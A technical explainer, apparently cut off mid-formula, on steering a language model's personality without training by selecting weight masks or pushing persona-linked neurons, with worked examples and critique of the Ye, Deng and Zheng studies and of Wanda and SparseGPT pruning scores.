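# Steering a Language Model's Personality by Selecting Sub-networks Without Training

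## What a persona sub-network is and what training-free means

A persona sub-network is the part of a trained language model that matters most when the model answers as one character or personality type. Researchers find it by running example texts through the model and recording which of its internal numbers grow large. Switching off the rest of the model, or strengthening the chosen part, then shifts the answers towards that personality. The method is training-free because it doesn't retrain the model. It also doesn't require describing the personality in the prompt.

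Suppose a user asks a model whether it would like to come to a big party. With one mask, a list of ones and zeros applied to the model's weights, it replies that it would rather see two friends at home. With another mask, it asks who else is coming and offers to bring people. The question and the stored weights are the same in both cases, and only the mask changes.

That exchange is invented, but Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) report real ones like it in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They built masks for different personality types and asked the model to describe its own personality. Its answer included the words "reserved and private" under the mask for INFP, an introverted type, and "energetic and outgoing" under the mask for ENFP, an extraverted type. They also gave the model a questionnaire and computed a margin that is positive for introversion and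 negative for extraversion. The unmasked model scored −2, the model with the INFP mask +9, and the model with the mask for ENFJ, another extraverted type, −3. The introvert mask therefore shifted the score by 11 points and the extravert mask by only 1, since the unmasked model already leaned towards extraversion.

These four-letter codes come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or choices: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Other studies use the Big Five, which places a person on five scales: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at these scales through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. The Big Five is widely used,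 though it has rivals, as *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges. Each scale is a trait, meaning one dimension of personality with a high end and a low end. A persona is any recognisable pattern of attitudes and style, so it can be an MBTI type, a named character such as Dr Watson, or a disposition such as wealth-seeking. Psychologists treat the Big Five traits as constructs, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) defines as properties that nobody can observe directly and that are measured in practice with a questionnaire. For a language model, the labels only name patterns in its answers, and Ye and colleagues note that MBTI is not a validated test.

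### Weights, neurons and masks

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and an MLP (or feed-forward) part, which processes each list separately.

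Both parts compute mostly with weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same whatever the text. Each column of a matrix corresponds to one input channel, meaning one position in the incoming list, and each row produces one output. An activation is the number that a channel or neuron takes while the model processes a given token, so it changes from token to token.

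Here is a matrix with four input channels and two output rows, first whole and then under two masks.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input activations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| Row 1, no mask | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Row 2, no mask | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 1, either mask | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2, introvert mask | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
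| Row 2, extravert mask | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each output is the sum of weight times activation along the row. For row 2 without a mask that is 1 + 6 − 8 + 1 = 0. A mask is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the matrix, and the model multiplies the two entry by entry before it uses the weights:

$$y = (W \odot M)x + b$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix, $M$ is the mask, $x$ is the list of input activations and $b$ is a fixed offset, which the example leaves out. The weights that the mask keeps form a sub-network. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask sets to zero, so both masks in the table have a sparsity of 50 percent. The masks are identical except that in row 2 one keeps channel 3 and the other keeps channel 1, which changes the second output from −2 to 7.

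Real masks for opposite personas resemble each other even more closely. Ye and colleagues masked the attention and MLP matrices of LLaMA-2-13B at 60 percent sparsity. Their introvert and extravert masks differed by 1.34 percent on average, and their judging and perceiving masks by 0.76 percent. Small differences can still add up, because each block takes the previous block's altered output as its input.

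Neurons sit inside the MLP. In most current models the MLP is gated, which means that one matrix controls how much of another's output gets through:

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A neuron is one hidden unit in this calculation. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as one column of the gate matrix followed by $\sigma$. That column is a row here because the paper writes the multiplication in the opposite order. LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each block, or about 459,000 in all.

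If row 2 of the table belonged to a gate matrix, the swap would decide whether a neuron fires. With the usual choice of $\sigma$, an input of −2 becomes about −0.24 and an input of 7 stays at about 7. Deng and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token when the output is above zero. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure activation one step later, after the gate has multiplied the output of $W_{\text{up}}$, so two studies can record different activations for the same neuron on the same token.

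### Zeroing weights or pushing neurons

Ye and colleagues keep some of the model's weights and set the rest to zero. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls this a multiplicative intervention in weight space. A softer version multiplies the unwanted weights by a fraction between zero and one, which shrinks them without removing them.

Deng and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the activations of selected neurons while the model writes. Their method, NPTI, raises the activations of neurons associated with the desired end of a trait and holds those for the opposite end at zero or below. In one example, the model is asked about a gathering of friends where the conversation turns to a divisive topic. With the neurons for introversion and agreeableness raised, it answers, "I tend to listen more than talk." Zheng and colleagues instead shift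 the activations of about 0.5 percent of neurons up or down by a fixed amount.

To see how these operations differ, suppose a neuron's activation on some token is 0.8. Zeroing it gives 0. Clamping it to at most zero also gives 0, but would leave an activation of −0.2 unchanged. Adding 0.5 gives 1.3 and would turn −0.2 into 0.3, so addition can switch on a neuron that the text itself leaves off. Removing a weight with a mask changes the output only when the channel feeding that weight has some activation, whereas the added amount is the same on every token.

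The word "sub-network" also has two meanings here. When researchers apply a mask, the sub-network is the part of the model that still runs. Lambert describes it as "a small subset of the model's weights", but at 60 percent sparsity it includes 40 percent of every masked matrix. When researchers push neurons, the sub-network is the set of neurons they push, and the rest keep working as before. Because the two percentages measure different things, comparing 40 percent with 0.5 percent doesn't show that the second study found a more compact personality.

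### What training-free rules out

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, measures the model's error on a set of examples. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps many times. A training-free method makes no gradient updates to the model's weights, to any added parameters, or to the mask. It uses only forward passes, in which researchers run text through the model and record its activations, and arithmetic on those records.

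A training-free method must leave the mask untrained too, because a model can be trained with all its weights frozen. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained only the mask in one experiment with small image classifiers. Ye and colleagues do not train the mask, although they state their aim as an optimisation problem, to find the mask that makes persona-consistent answers most probable. Instead of solving that problem directly, they score each weight using activation statistics, keep the highest-scoring weights in each row, and then check how the masked model behaves. By their account, the process takes minutes, compared with hours to days for fine-tuning.

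Even without training, researchers still have many choices to make. They have to supply the example texts and decide which count as introverted. They also have to set the cut-off for selecting neurons. Deng and colleagues keep a neuron if it is active at least 10 percentage points more often at one end of the trait than at the other. Researchers must also set the intervention strength, a multiplier that controls how strongly the model is steered. Deng and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one with the highest personality score among those that kept the text about as fluent as prompting did. Zheng and colleagues also restricted their method to the upper twenty blocks of LLaMA-3-8B, after plots of the activations showed high-trait and low-trait answers separating there.

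These settings can decide whether the method works. With one of the two scoring rules that Ye and colleagues tried, the model took on the intended MBTI type for 11 of the 16 types (68.75 percent) at 40 percent sparsity, but for only 7 (43.75 percent) at 60 percent. Trying several settings and keeping the best is a much coarser way of fitting to data than gradient training, but it is still fitting, so a setting chosen that way should be tested on new questions before anyone trusts its score.

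### Lottery tickets, pruning and specialised neurons

Pruning means removing weights from a network, usually to make it smaller or cheaper to run. The best-known idea to come out of this work is the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. It holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a sub-network that could, if trained alone, match the accuracy of the whole in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the survivors to their starting values and trained again. On small image-recognition networks the tickets were 10 to 20 percent of the original size or less. When they gave a ticket new random starting weights, it did far worse, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain its success. (Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share of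 weights that remain, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

Ye and colleagues cite this as their motivation and suggest that one model holds several winning tickets, one per persona. The analogy is loose because the test of a winning ticket is how well it learns when trained from its starting weights, while a persona mask is applied to an already trained model with no further training.

Two pruning methods are more closely related. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) removes 50 to 60 percent of a large language model's weights in one go, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining, but it adjusts the weights that remain. Sun, Liu and colleagues' *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which ranks weights by size and by how active their input channels are, deletes the lowest and leaves the rest unchanged. With half its weights removed,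 LLaMA-65B averaged 66.67 percent on a set of standard tasks, compared with 66.97 percent when whole. The smaller LLaMA-7B fell from 59.99 to 54.21 percent.

Wanda's ranking depends on activations, and therefore on the text used to produce them, called the calibration set. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of ordinary web text because they wanted the model to keep its general abilities. Ye and colleagues used persona-specific text instead, to keep the weights most active on, say, introverted answers. They also devised a contrastive version that compares two opposing personas directly.

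Research on neurons developed separately. Dai and colleagues, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), located neurons tied to particular facts. Suppressing those neurons weakened the model's expression of the facts, and amplifying them strengthened it. Tang, Luo and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), fed LLaMA-2-70B text in seven languages, picked out the 1 percent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on one or two languages, and set those neurons to zero one language at a time. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Deng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the language study, applied its definition of an active neuron to personality and credit it for the idea of switching off the opposing neurons.

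### Why a working mask does not prove a separate module

Ye and colleagues write of language models that human-like behaviours are "already embedded in their parameter space". In one sense this must be right, because a masked model contains no weight that the original lacked. But if a mask makes a model behave like an introvert, it does not follow that the surviving weights formed a distinct unit before anyone selected them.

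A mask that works does not show that the part it selects was already a unit. The most striking evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who took untrained networks with random weights and applied masks derived from trained copies of the same networks. Accuracy at reading handwritten digits rose from chance, about 10 percent, to 80 percent with the best of their simple selection rules. Random weights contain no digit-reading module, so the selection produced the ability, and the mask supplied the information about digits. Zhou and colleagues sum this up as "masking is training". The parallel with personas is limited, because a trained language model can already play an introvert when prompted, so a persona mask has far less to supply.

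The persona studies give further reasons for doubt. If the introvert and extravert masks differ by 1.34 percent, nearly everything in the "introvert sub-network" is also in the extravert one. Traces of a trait also appear throughout the model. In one block of LLaMA-3-8B, Zheng and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on high-openness and low-openness texts. For 40.5 percent of the neurons, the two averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart, which is conventionally a large effect. For agreeableness, the least widespread trait, the share was still 21.4 percent. They select only about 70 neurons per block because they also require a large absolute difference, so the small size of the selection reflects their choice of threshold. They also describe many neurons as multifunctional, serving general knowledge as well as personality.

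A mask might also work without isolating anything. Lambert's explanation is that the weights least tied to a persona push the model towards other personalities, and that removing them lets the wanted one come through. On that account, the mask changes the balance among tendencies that share most of their weights. Ye and colleagues reply with a causal argument, that restoring certain masked layers partly returned the model to its original type. This is evidence that the masks in those layers contribute to the change, but weights that contribute to introversion can also contribute to many other things.

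A harder test of whether a sub-network is a real module is to remove it, which should make the model lose that one persona and leave the others nearly unchanged. The language neurons come closer to passing this test than anything in the personality work, but switching off the Chinese neurons still lowered the French score from 4.19 to 3.56.

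## Choosing the trait and collecting contrasting examples

Activations exist only while a model is processing text, so researchers can't look up the introversion neurons in the stored weights. They have to run the model on text that shows the persona. Usually they also run it on a matched set that shows the opposite, because most of the activity that introverted text produces also occurs with any other text. For example, neurons fire for English grammar, question marks and the word "I". Subtracting one set's average activations from the other's removes what the two sets share. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most steering methods use pairs of this kind, in which one text shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite or its absence.

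Some methods do not need examples of an opposite trait. Ye and colleagues build their basic masks from persona text alone, which suits fictional characters such as Dr Watson, who has no obvious opposite. Their contrastive masks need a natural pair, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting.

### What a contrast picks up by accident

Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including confounds, which are differences unrelated to the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common confounds. Published pairs can be loosely matched. For example, one formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two requests differ in formality, but also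 in medium, reader and probably length.

Suppose a researcher wants extraversion neurons and collects answers like these:

- Bad pair: "The party was great, I met twenty people!" against "I spent the evening in the library with a book."
- Good pair: "I'd go to the party and try to meet everyone there" against "I'd go to the party and talk to one old friend."

The good answers respond to the same question, mention the same event and are each eleven words long. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of tokens on which each of two neurons is active, averaged over many such pairs.

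| Neuron fires on | Bad pairs: extravert | Bad pairs: introvert | Gap | Good pairs: extravert | Good pairs: introvert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagerness for company | 40 | 15 | +25 | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| Talk of parties | 50 | 5 | +45 | 50 | 48 | +2 |

Both neurons pass the 10-point cut-off that Deng and colleagues use on the bad pairs, and the party neuron scores higher. Turning it up might make the model bring up parties when someone asks about a tax return. The party neuron falls below the cut-off on the good pairs.

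Answer length can also affect which neurons are selected, even when activity is measured as a share of tokens. A neuron that fires only on the first ten tokens of an answer is active on 20 percent of a 50-token answer and 5 percent of a 200-token one. That 15-point gap would be enough to select the neuron. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since introverts may well say less. Researchers have to decide which of the differences that accompany a trait are part of it, because the calculation counts them all in the same way.

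Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately added a confound to their training data to measure how much it weakened steering. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Each vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average over all their concepts. For ten concepts, they compared a training set with a natural mix of topics to one of equal size in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single topic. With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic was responsible for the loss. The experiment tested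 vectors, but neuron selection starts from the same kind of difference and should have the same problem.

The answer format can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task where models succeeded on contradictory sentences almost only when they output the label "contradiction". Subtracting failures from successes therefore gave a direction for the label. Multiple-choice personality data carries the same risk if the introverted option usually has the same letter.

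The cleanest pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with a hundred subjects for each concept. Personality is harder to confine to one word, because it shows in what someone chooses to do and say. A workable compromise is to contrast behaviours within the same situation, as *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) does. It then rewrites the texts with different vocabulary and sentence structure, and finds that the selected features still respond to the trait.

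### PersonalityBench

Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench to supply large numbers of matched contrasting examples. For finding neurons, it provides descriptions of people and questions to ask them, and the model under study writes the answers.

To make the descriptions, the researchers split each Big Five trait into narrower facets. Openness, for instance, includes imagination, artistic interests and adventurousness. ChatGPT turned the facets into short descriptions addressed to "you", one for each end of each trait. The researchers corrected these by hand and used them as examples for generating more.

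The questions are based on IPIP-NEO-300, a public questionnaire of 300 statements about everyday behaviour. Liking to visit new places, for example, counts towards the facet of adventurousness. The researchers gave ChatGPT a facet, an example and a topic such as technology or the arts, and asked for ten questions of at least 100 words, each describing a dilemma or a difficult choice. They told it to avoid words like "enthusiastic", which would bias the answer. ChatGPT then looked for faults in each question and revised it. This produced 180,000 questions, about 36,000 per trait. The model answers each question twice, once as a person at the high end of the trait and once as a person at the low end, so the topic and the task are the same for both answers.

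Five Chinese undergraduates with certified English checked a sample of 400 questions and 50 descriptions. They judged whether people at opposite ends of the trait would answer each question differently, wrote down how, and looked for leading or biased wording. Depending on the trait, at least three of the five agreed that 90 percent (extraversion) to 99 percent (agreeableness) of the questions could separate the two ends, and that at least 94 percent were unbiased. This is good support for the questions, but half of the sample came from the separate set that Deng and colleagues use for scoring. Outside that set, the students checked about 200 of 180,000 questions.

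The check also doesn't cover the answers the model then writes. If the model plays a disagreeable person only weakly, the activations still go into the average. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) guards against this with an LLM judge, a second language model that scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows a trait. The researchers kept a trait only if enough pairs of encouraging and discouraging prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart.

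Zheng and colleagues use a small part of the same data. For each trait, they take the first 1,000 questions in file order and pair each one with a random description of the high end from a pool of 80, then do the same for the low end with another 80. Varying the descriptions keeps any single phrase from dominating the average. Taking the questions in order is less careful than sampling them, because ChatGPT wrote them in batches of ten on one facet and topic. If the file keeps that order, the first 1,000 may cover relatively few facets and topics. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how representative the examples are.

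The range of topics in the examples seems to matter even when the two contrasting sets match. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics and applied Deng and colleagues' 10-point rule within each one. After compressing the activity of the selected neurons into a few dimensions, they found that the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. They conclude that a model's personality depends on the situation, much as psychologists say of people. I/E neurons found on questions about work may then be the wrong ones for a party. But the study measured how often the selected neurons fire, not how much their firing differs between the high and low sides of a trait, so some of the distance may come from neurons responding to the topic itself.

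### How many examples are enough

Ye and colleagues use far less text: 128 randomly sampled sentences of at most 512 tokens. One source is a set of questions and answers written to match the MBTI types. Another is Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which pair answers that show a behaviour, such as wealth-seeking, with answers that show its opposite. The third is RoleAgentBench, a collection of scripted dialogues for named characters. They pad the texts to a fixed length, so padding would make up more of the averages for a set of shorter texts unless the calculation excludes it.

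To see how much text the method needs, the researchers built masks using between 5 and 100 samples and tested them on multiple-choice questions about what a character would say.

| Accuracy (%) with | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 39.69 | 43.65 | 46.83 | 47.62 | 50.79 |
| Friends | 29.59 | 30.61 | 33.67 | 35.71 | 36.73 |
| The Big Bang Theory | 31.82 | 38.64 | 45.45 | 47.73 | 50.00 |

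Accuracy rises with each increase in sample size in all three rows. The gains slow down, but they don't saturate after 20 samples, contrary to what Ye and colleagues write. Between 20 and 100 samples, accuracy rises by another 3 to 5 points. On Sherlock, it rises by 3.17 points from 50 to 100 samples, compared with 0.79 from 20 to 50.

The tests are also too small to show whether more examples would help. The reported percentages are consistent with 98 test questions for *Friends* and 44 for *The Big Bang Theory*, so the gains after 20 samples are three questions and two, respectively. (The Sherlock row fits 126 questions, but elsewhere in the paper the Sherlock scores fit 38 and the Harry Potter scores fit 126, so the row may be mislabeled.) With 98 questions and an accuracy near 35 percent, the standard error is almost 5 points. Ye and colleagues used only one random seed. Repeating the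 test with different samples of the same size would show how much the results depend on which sentences are chosen. The results support the claim that a few dozen examples are enough to get a working mask, but they don't show that adding more wouldn't help.

### Filtering for questions that bring the persona out

In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) look for questions where the persona changes the answer, because many questions get much the same answer whatever the persona. This filter needs only forward passes, but the method as a whole isn't training-free because they then train their mask with gradients.

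They start with a general collection of instructions and a written description of the target persona. For each question $q$ they run the model once with the target description in the prompt and once with each of $r$ randomly chosen other personas. At every one of the model's $B$ blocks they take the internal state $h$ at the last token of the input, and compute

$$s(q)=\frac{1}{Br}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{(b)}_{P_j}(q),\,h^{(b)}_{\text{target}}(q)\big)\Big)$$

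The term in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two states point the same way and grows as they diverge. If the cosine similarity is 0.95 with one reference persona and 0.85 with another, the distances are 0.05 and 0.15 and their average is 0.10. Kim and colleagues rank the questions by this score and keep the top 40 percent. A larger model then rewrites the stored answers in the persona's voice while keeping their content.

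One example persona is a 44-year-old financial analyst. An LLM judge scored how well the model played the part. The model got 37.54 out of 100 when asked for a story about a lost bird, and 86.33 when asked how the stock market works, a question the filter had picked. Across ten personas, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 84.86 on the 20 highest-ranked questions for each persona and 60.00 on random questions.

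The filter helps less in choosing calibration text than those numbers suggest. A mask trained on unfiltered questions with their original answers scored 32.50 for role-play. Filtering the questions alone raised that to 39.36, rewriting the answers to express the persona alone raised it to 78.80, and doing both raised it to 80.19. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the rewriting. Kim and colleagues also chose the test questions with the same score used for filtering, which if anything favours the filter.

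The filter can also bring back the topic confound. Cosine distance doesn't separate subject from manner, so a question about the stock market may set the analyst apart because of its subject. That may be what the researchers want for a character who works in finance, but for extraversion it could fill the calibration set with examples about parties.

### Which tokens to record

Deng and colleagues count activations over all the tokens that the model generates, so they record the trait while the model is expressing it. But two answers to the same question can diverge in length and subject as they go on, which brings back the confounds that sharing a question had kept out. Generation also takes time, although at their reported 0.11 seconds per question, 36,000 questions take only about 66 minutes on one graphics processor.

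Zheng and colleagues record the model's activations only at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Both prompts in a contrasting pair contain the same question and end with "Response:", so any difference in activations must come from the personality description. This isolates the effect of the description, but only while the model is preparing to play the part. The method would miss a neuron that becomes active only when the model turns down an invitation halfway through an answer.

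Steering methods differ in the same way. A widely used recipe in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) takes activations from the last token, while *The Assistant Axis* averages them over the whole response. Comparing the two personality studies doesn't show which approach is better, because Zheng and colleagues also changed the number of questions, the activation they measured and the selection rule.

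### Whether the method distils the prompt

In both studies, the contrast comes from prompts that told the model whom to play. One could therefore call the method a distillation of the prompt, because it records the prompt's effect inside the model and reproduces it later without the prompt. For Zheng and colleagues, this description is almost literal. Relying on prompts also means that the neurons reflect the model's stereotypes. When Deng and colleagues simply told LLaMA-3-8B to be introverted and agreeable, it answered that heated conversations made it "anxious and uncomfortable", which sounds more like neuroticism. Activations recorded from such answers would mix neuroticism with the intended traits.

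The selected neurons might also have more to do with obeying instructions than with personality. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested something similar for values such as tradition and power. They collected answers to real users' questions, some with a prompt telling the model to hold a value and some without. Within each group, they subtracted the average activation of answers that didn't express the value from that of answers that did, which gave one direction for prompted answers and one for unprompted answers. The two directions overlapped, but the part found only with prompts strengthened compliance with instructions in general, even in translation.

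That result may overstate the problem for personality neurons. In Han and colleagues' prompted group, the model was always instructed to express the value, so the answers that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. Deng and colleagues compare two sets of answers that both follow an instruction, so the effect of following instructions should mostly cancel out. It would cancel less well if the model followed one instruction more readily than the other, as might happen when a model trained to be helpful is told to be disagreeable.

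Ye and colleagues avoid some of this by having the model only read existing answers and scripts, but they give up control over topic and wording. A script about Sherlock Holmes, for example, mentions crimes and London streets whoever is speaking. Han and colleagues' unprompted group suggests a way to avoid both problems. The model could answer ordinary questions without a persona, a judge could sort the answers by trait, and researchers could then compare answers to the same question that score high and low on the trait.

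## Selecting weights with a pruning mask

Ye and colleagues use example texts for a persona to score every weight in the attention and MLP matrices, about 12.7 billion weights in LLaMA-2-13B. The basic score combines a weight's size with how active its input channel is on those texts.

### Scoring a weight

To measure activity, the researchers run the calibration texts through the model and average the size of each channel's activation, ignoring its sign:

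$$A_p[j]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h_j(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation of channel $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the texts for persona $p$. If a channel takes the values 2, −2, 1 and −3 on four tokens, the average of its absolute values is 2. With the signs left in, the average would be −0.5, which would understate how active the channel is.

The score of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is

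$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot A_p[j]$$

Deleting that weight changes the row's output on each token by $w_{ij}h_j$, so the score is the average size of the change. A low score means deleting the weight on its own would hardly affect how the matrix processes introverted text. But a weight that is essential for processing English text in general can score just as high as one tied to introversion.

This is nearly the score that Sun and colleagues introduced with Wanda. They multiply size by activity because a few channels in large language models have activations about 100 times larger than usual, so a small weight on one of those channels can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. To test this, they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The full model's perplexity was 5.68. Removing the smallest weights in each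 matrix raised it to 17.29, while Wanda raised it to 7.26.

Sun and colleagues measure a channel's activity by the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and they report that this works better than using absolute values. Ye and colleagues use the average absolute value instead and don't discuss the change. Suppose one channel is at 1 on every token, and another is at 10 on one token in ten and at 0 otherwise. Both have an average absolute activation of 1, but with squares the second counts for about 3.2 times as much as the first. A trait that shows in only a few words of an answer, such as the words that turn down an invitation, might produce bursts like this, so Sun and colleagues' measure could suit personas better.

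*Wanda++* (Yang, 2025) improves on Wanda's score for general use by adding gradients computed within each block, and lowers perplexity by up to 32 percent compared with Wanda. The method needs gradients, so it isn't training-free in the sense used here.

### Keeping the top weights in each row

If a row has $n$ inputs and the sparsity is $\rho$, the mask keeps the $K$ weights with the highest scores, where

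$$K=\lfloor(1-\rho)\,n\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. At 60 percent sparsity, a row with 5,120 inputs keeps 2,048 of them.

Here is one row with four inputs, of which each mask keeps half.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Average activation, introvert text | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Introvert score | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 and 3 |
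| Average activation, extravert text | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Extravert score | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1 and 3 |

The introvert mask drops the largest weight in the row because that weight's input is barely active on introverted text. It also drops the weight on input 4 because that weight is so small, even though the input is quite active. Both masks keep the weight on input 3, although that input is equally active on both kinds of text and so doesn't help distinguish them.

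Ranking within rows leaves every output with the same number of inputs. Sun and colleagues found that this helps language models. Perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.95 when they ranked weights across a whole matrix instead. Ranking within columns would give every persona the same mask, because all the weights in a column share one input channel and multiplying them by its activity can't change their order.

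Much of a row-wise ranking also depends on the sizes of the weights and on the few channels with large activations on almost any text, neither of which changes between personas. This helps to explain why the introvert and extravert masks are so alike. When Sun and colleagues reduced the calibration set from 128 passages of web text to one, perplexity rose only from 7.26 to 7.66. This stability is useful for making a smaller general-purpose model, but it suggests that the choice of text has limited influence on the mask.

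### Applying the mask fully or partly

With the mask applied, each matrix computes $y=(W\odot M)x+b$. Suppose the four inputs in the example have activations 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 for the next token. The row's output is then 0.45 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.80 without a mask, 0.30 with the introvert mask and 0.95 with the extravert mask.

For the softer version, which they call a soft gate, Ye and colleagues replace the mask with

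$$G=M+\gamma(1-M),\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

so a weight that the mask keeps is multiplied by 1 and any other weight by $\gamma$. Leaving out the fixed offset $b$, the output becomes

$$(W\odot G)x=(1-\gamma)\,(W\odot M)x+\gamma\,Wx$$

This blends the masked and unmasked outputs. With $\gamma=0.5$, the introvert output in the example is 0.55, halfway between 0.30 and 0.80. The blend is exact only for a single matrix. Later blocks receive altered inputs and apply nonlinear functions, so a half-strength gate may not produce a half-introverted answer. The gate also removes any saving in computation, because the masked weights are no longer zero. Ye and colleagues offer the gate as an option but report no results for it.

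### The SparseGPT-style variant

Wanda considers each weight separately, but many input channels rise and fall together. If two channels carry almost the same signal, the model can lose the weight on one of them at little cost, as long as the weight on the other changes to compensate. *SparseGPT* scores a weight by the error that remains after the best such adjustment:

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

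The matrix $H$ records how strongly each pair of channels is active together on the calibration text. Take two channels that each have an average squared activation of 1 and whose average product is 0.9. The entry $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is then $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26, so deleting the weight increases the error by $0.19w^2$, compared with $w^2$ if the channels were unrelated.

Ye and colleagues call their second method "Sparse" and describe it as a refinement inspired by this approach. They keep only the diagonal of $H$, which holds each channel's own average squared activation, and add a small constant $\lambda$ for numerical stability. They don't write out the resulting score. Following the original formula would give

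$$w_{ij}^2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]+\lambda\big)$$

As Sun and colleagues show, when $\lambda$ is zero, this is the square of the original Wanda score, up to a constant factor. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the two methods should produce almost the same masks. The only real difference is that one averages absolute values and the other averages squares.

The results don't fit that description. At 60 percent sparsity, the Sparse method succeeded on 75 percent of the MBTI types and Wanda on 43.75 percent. Ye and colleagues also mention processing the matrices in blocks of 128 columns, as *SparseGPT* does, which suggests they ran something closer to the original algorithm, with the whole of $H$. They say they apply the scores "column-wise", but if that meant ranking weights within a single column, the persona text would have no effect.

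The original algorithm also adjusts the surviving weights, and whether Ye and colleagues did the same affects what their results mean. They state that their masks leave the original weights unmodified. If so, the full score would select weights as if the survivors were going to be adjusted, when they never are. This would probably do little harm to ordinary text. In a test without any adjustment, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.41 with the *SparseGPT* score and 7.26 with Wanda's. If the weights did change, the result would no longer be a sub-network of the original model and would be weaker evidence that the personality was already in the model. Confirming which version they used would require the code that produced the masks.

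### Comparing two personas directly

In the worked example, both masks spend half of their places on input 3, which doesn't distinguish the personas. Contrastive pruning avoids this by scoring weights on the difference between two opposing sets of text. The Wanda version uses

$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{v_j^{+}+v_j^{-}}+\varepsilon}\right)$$

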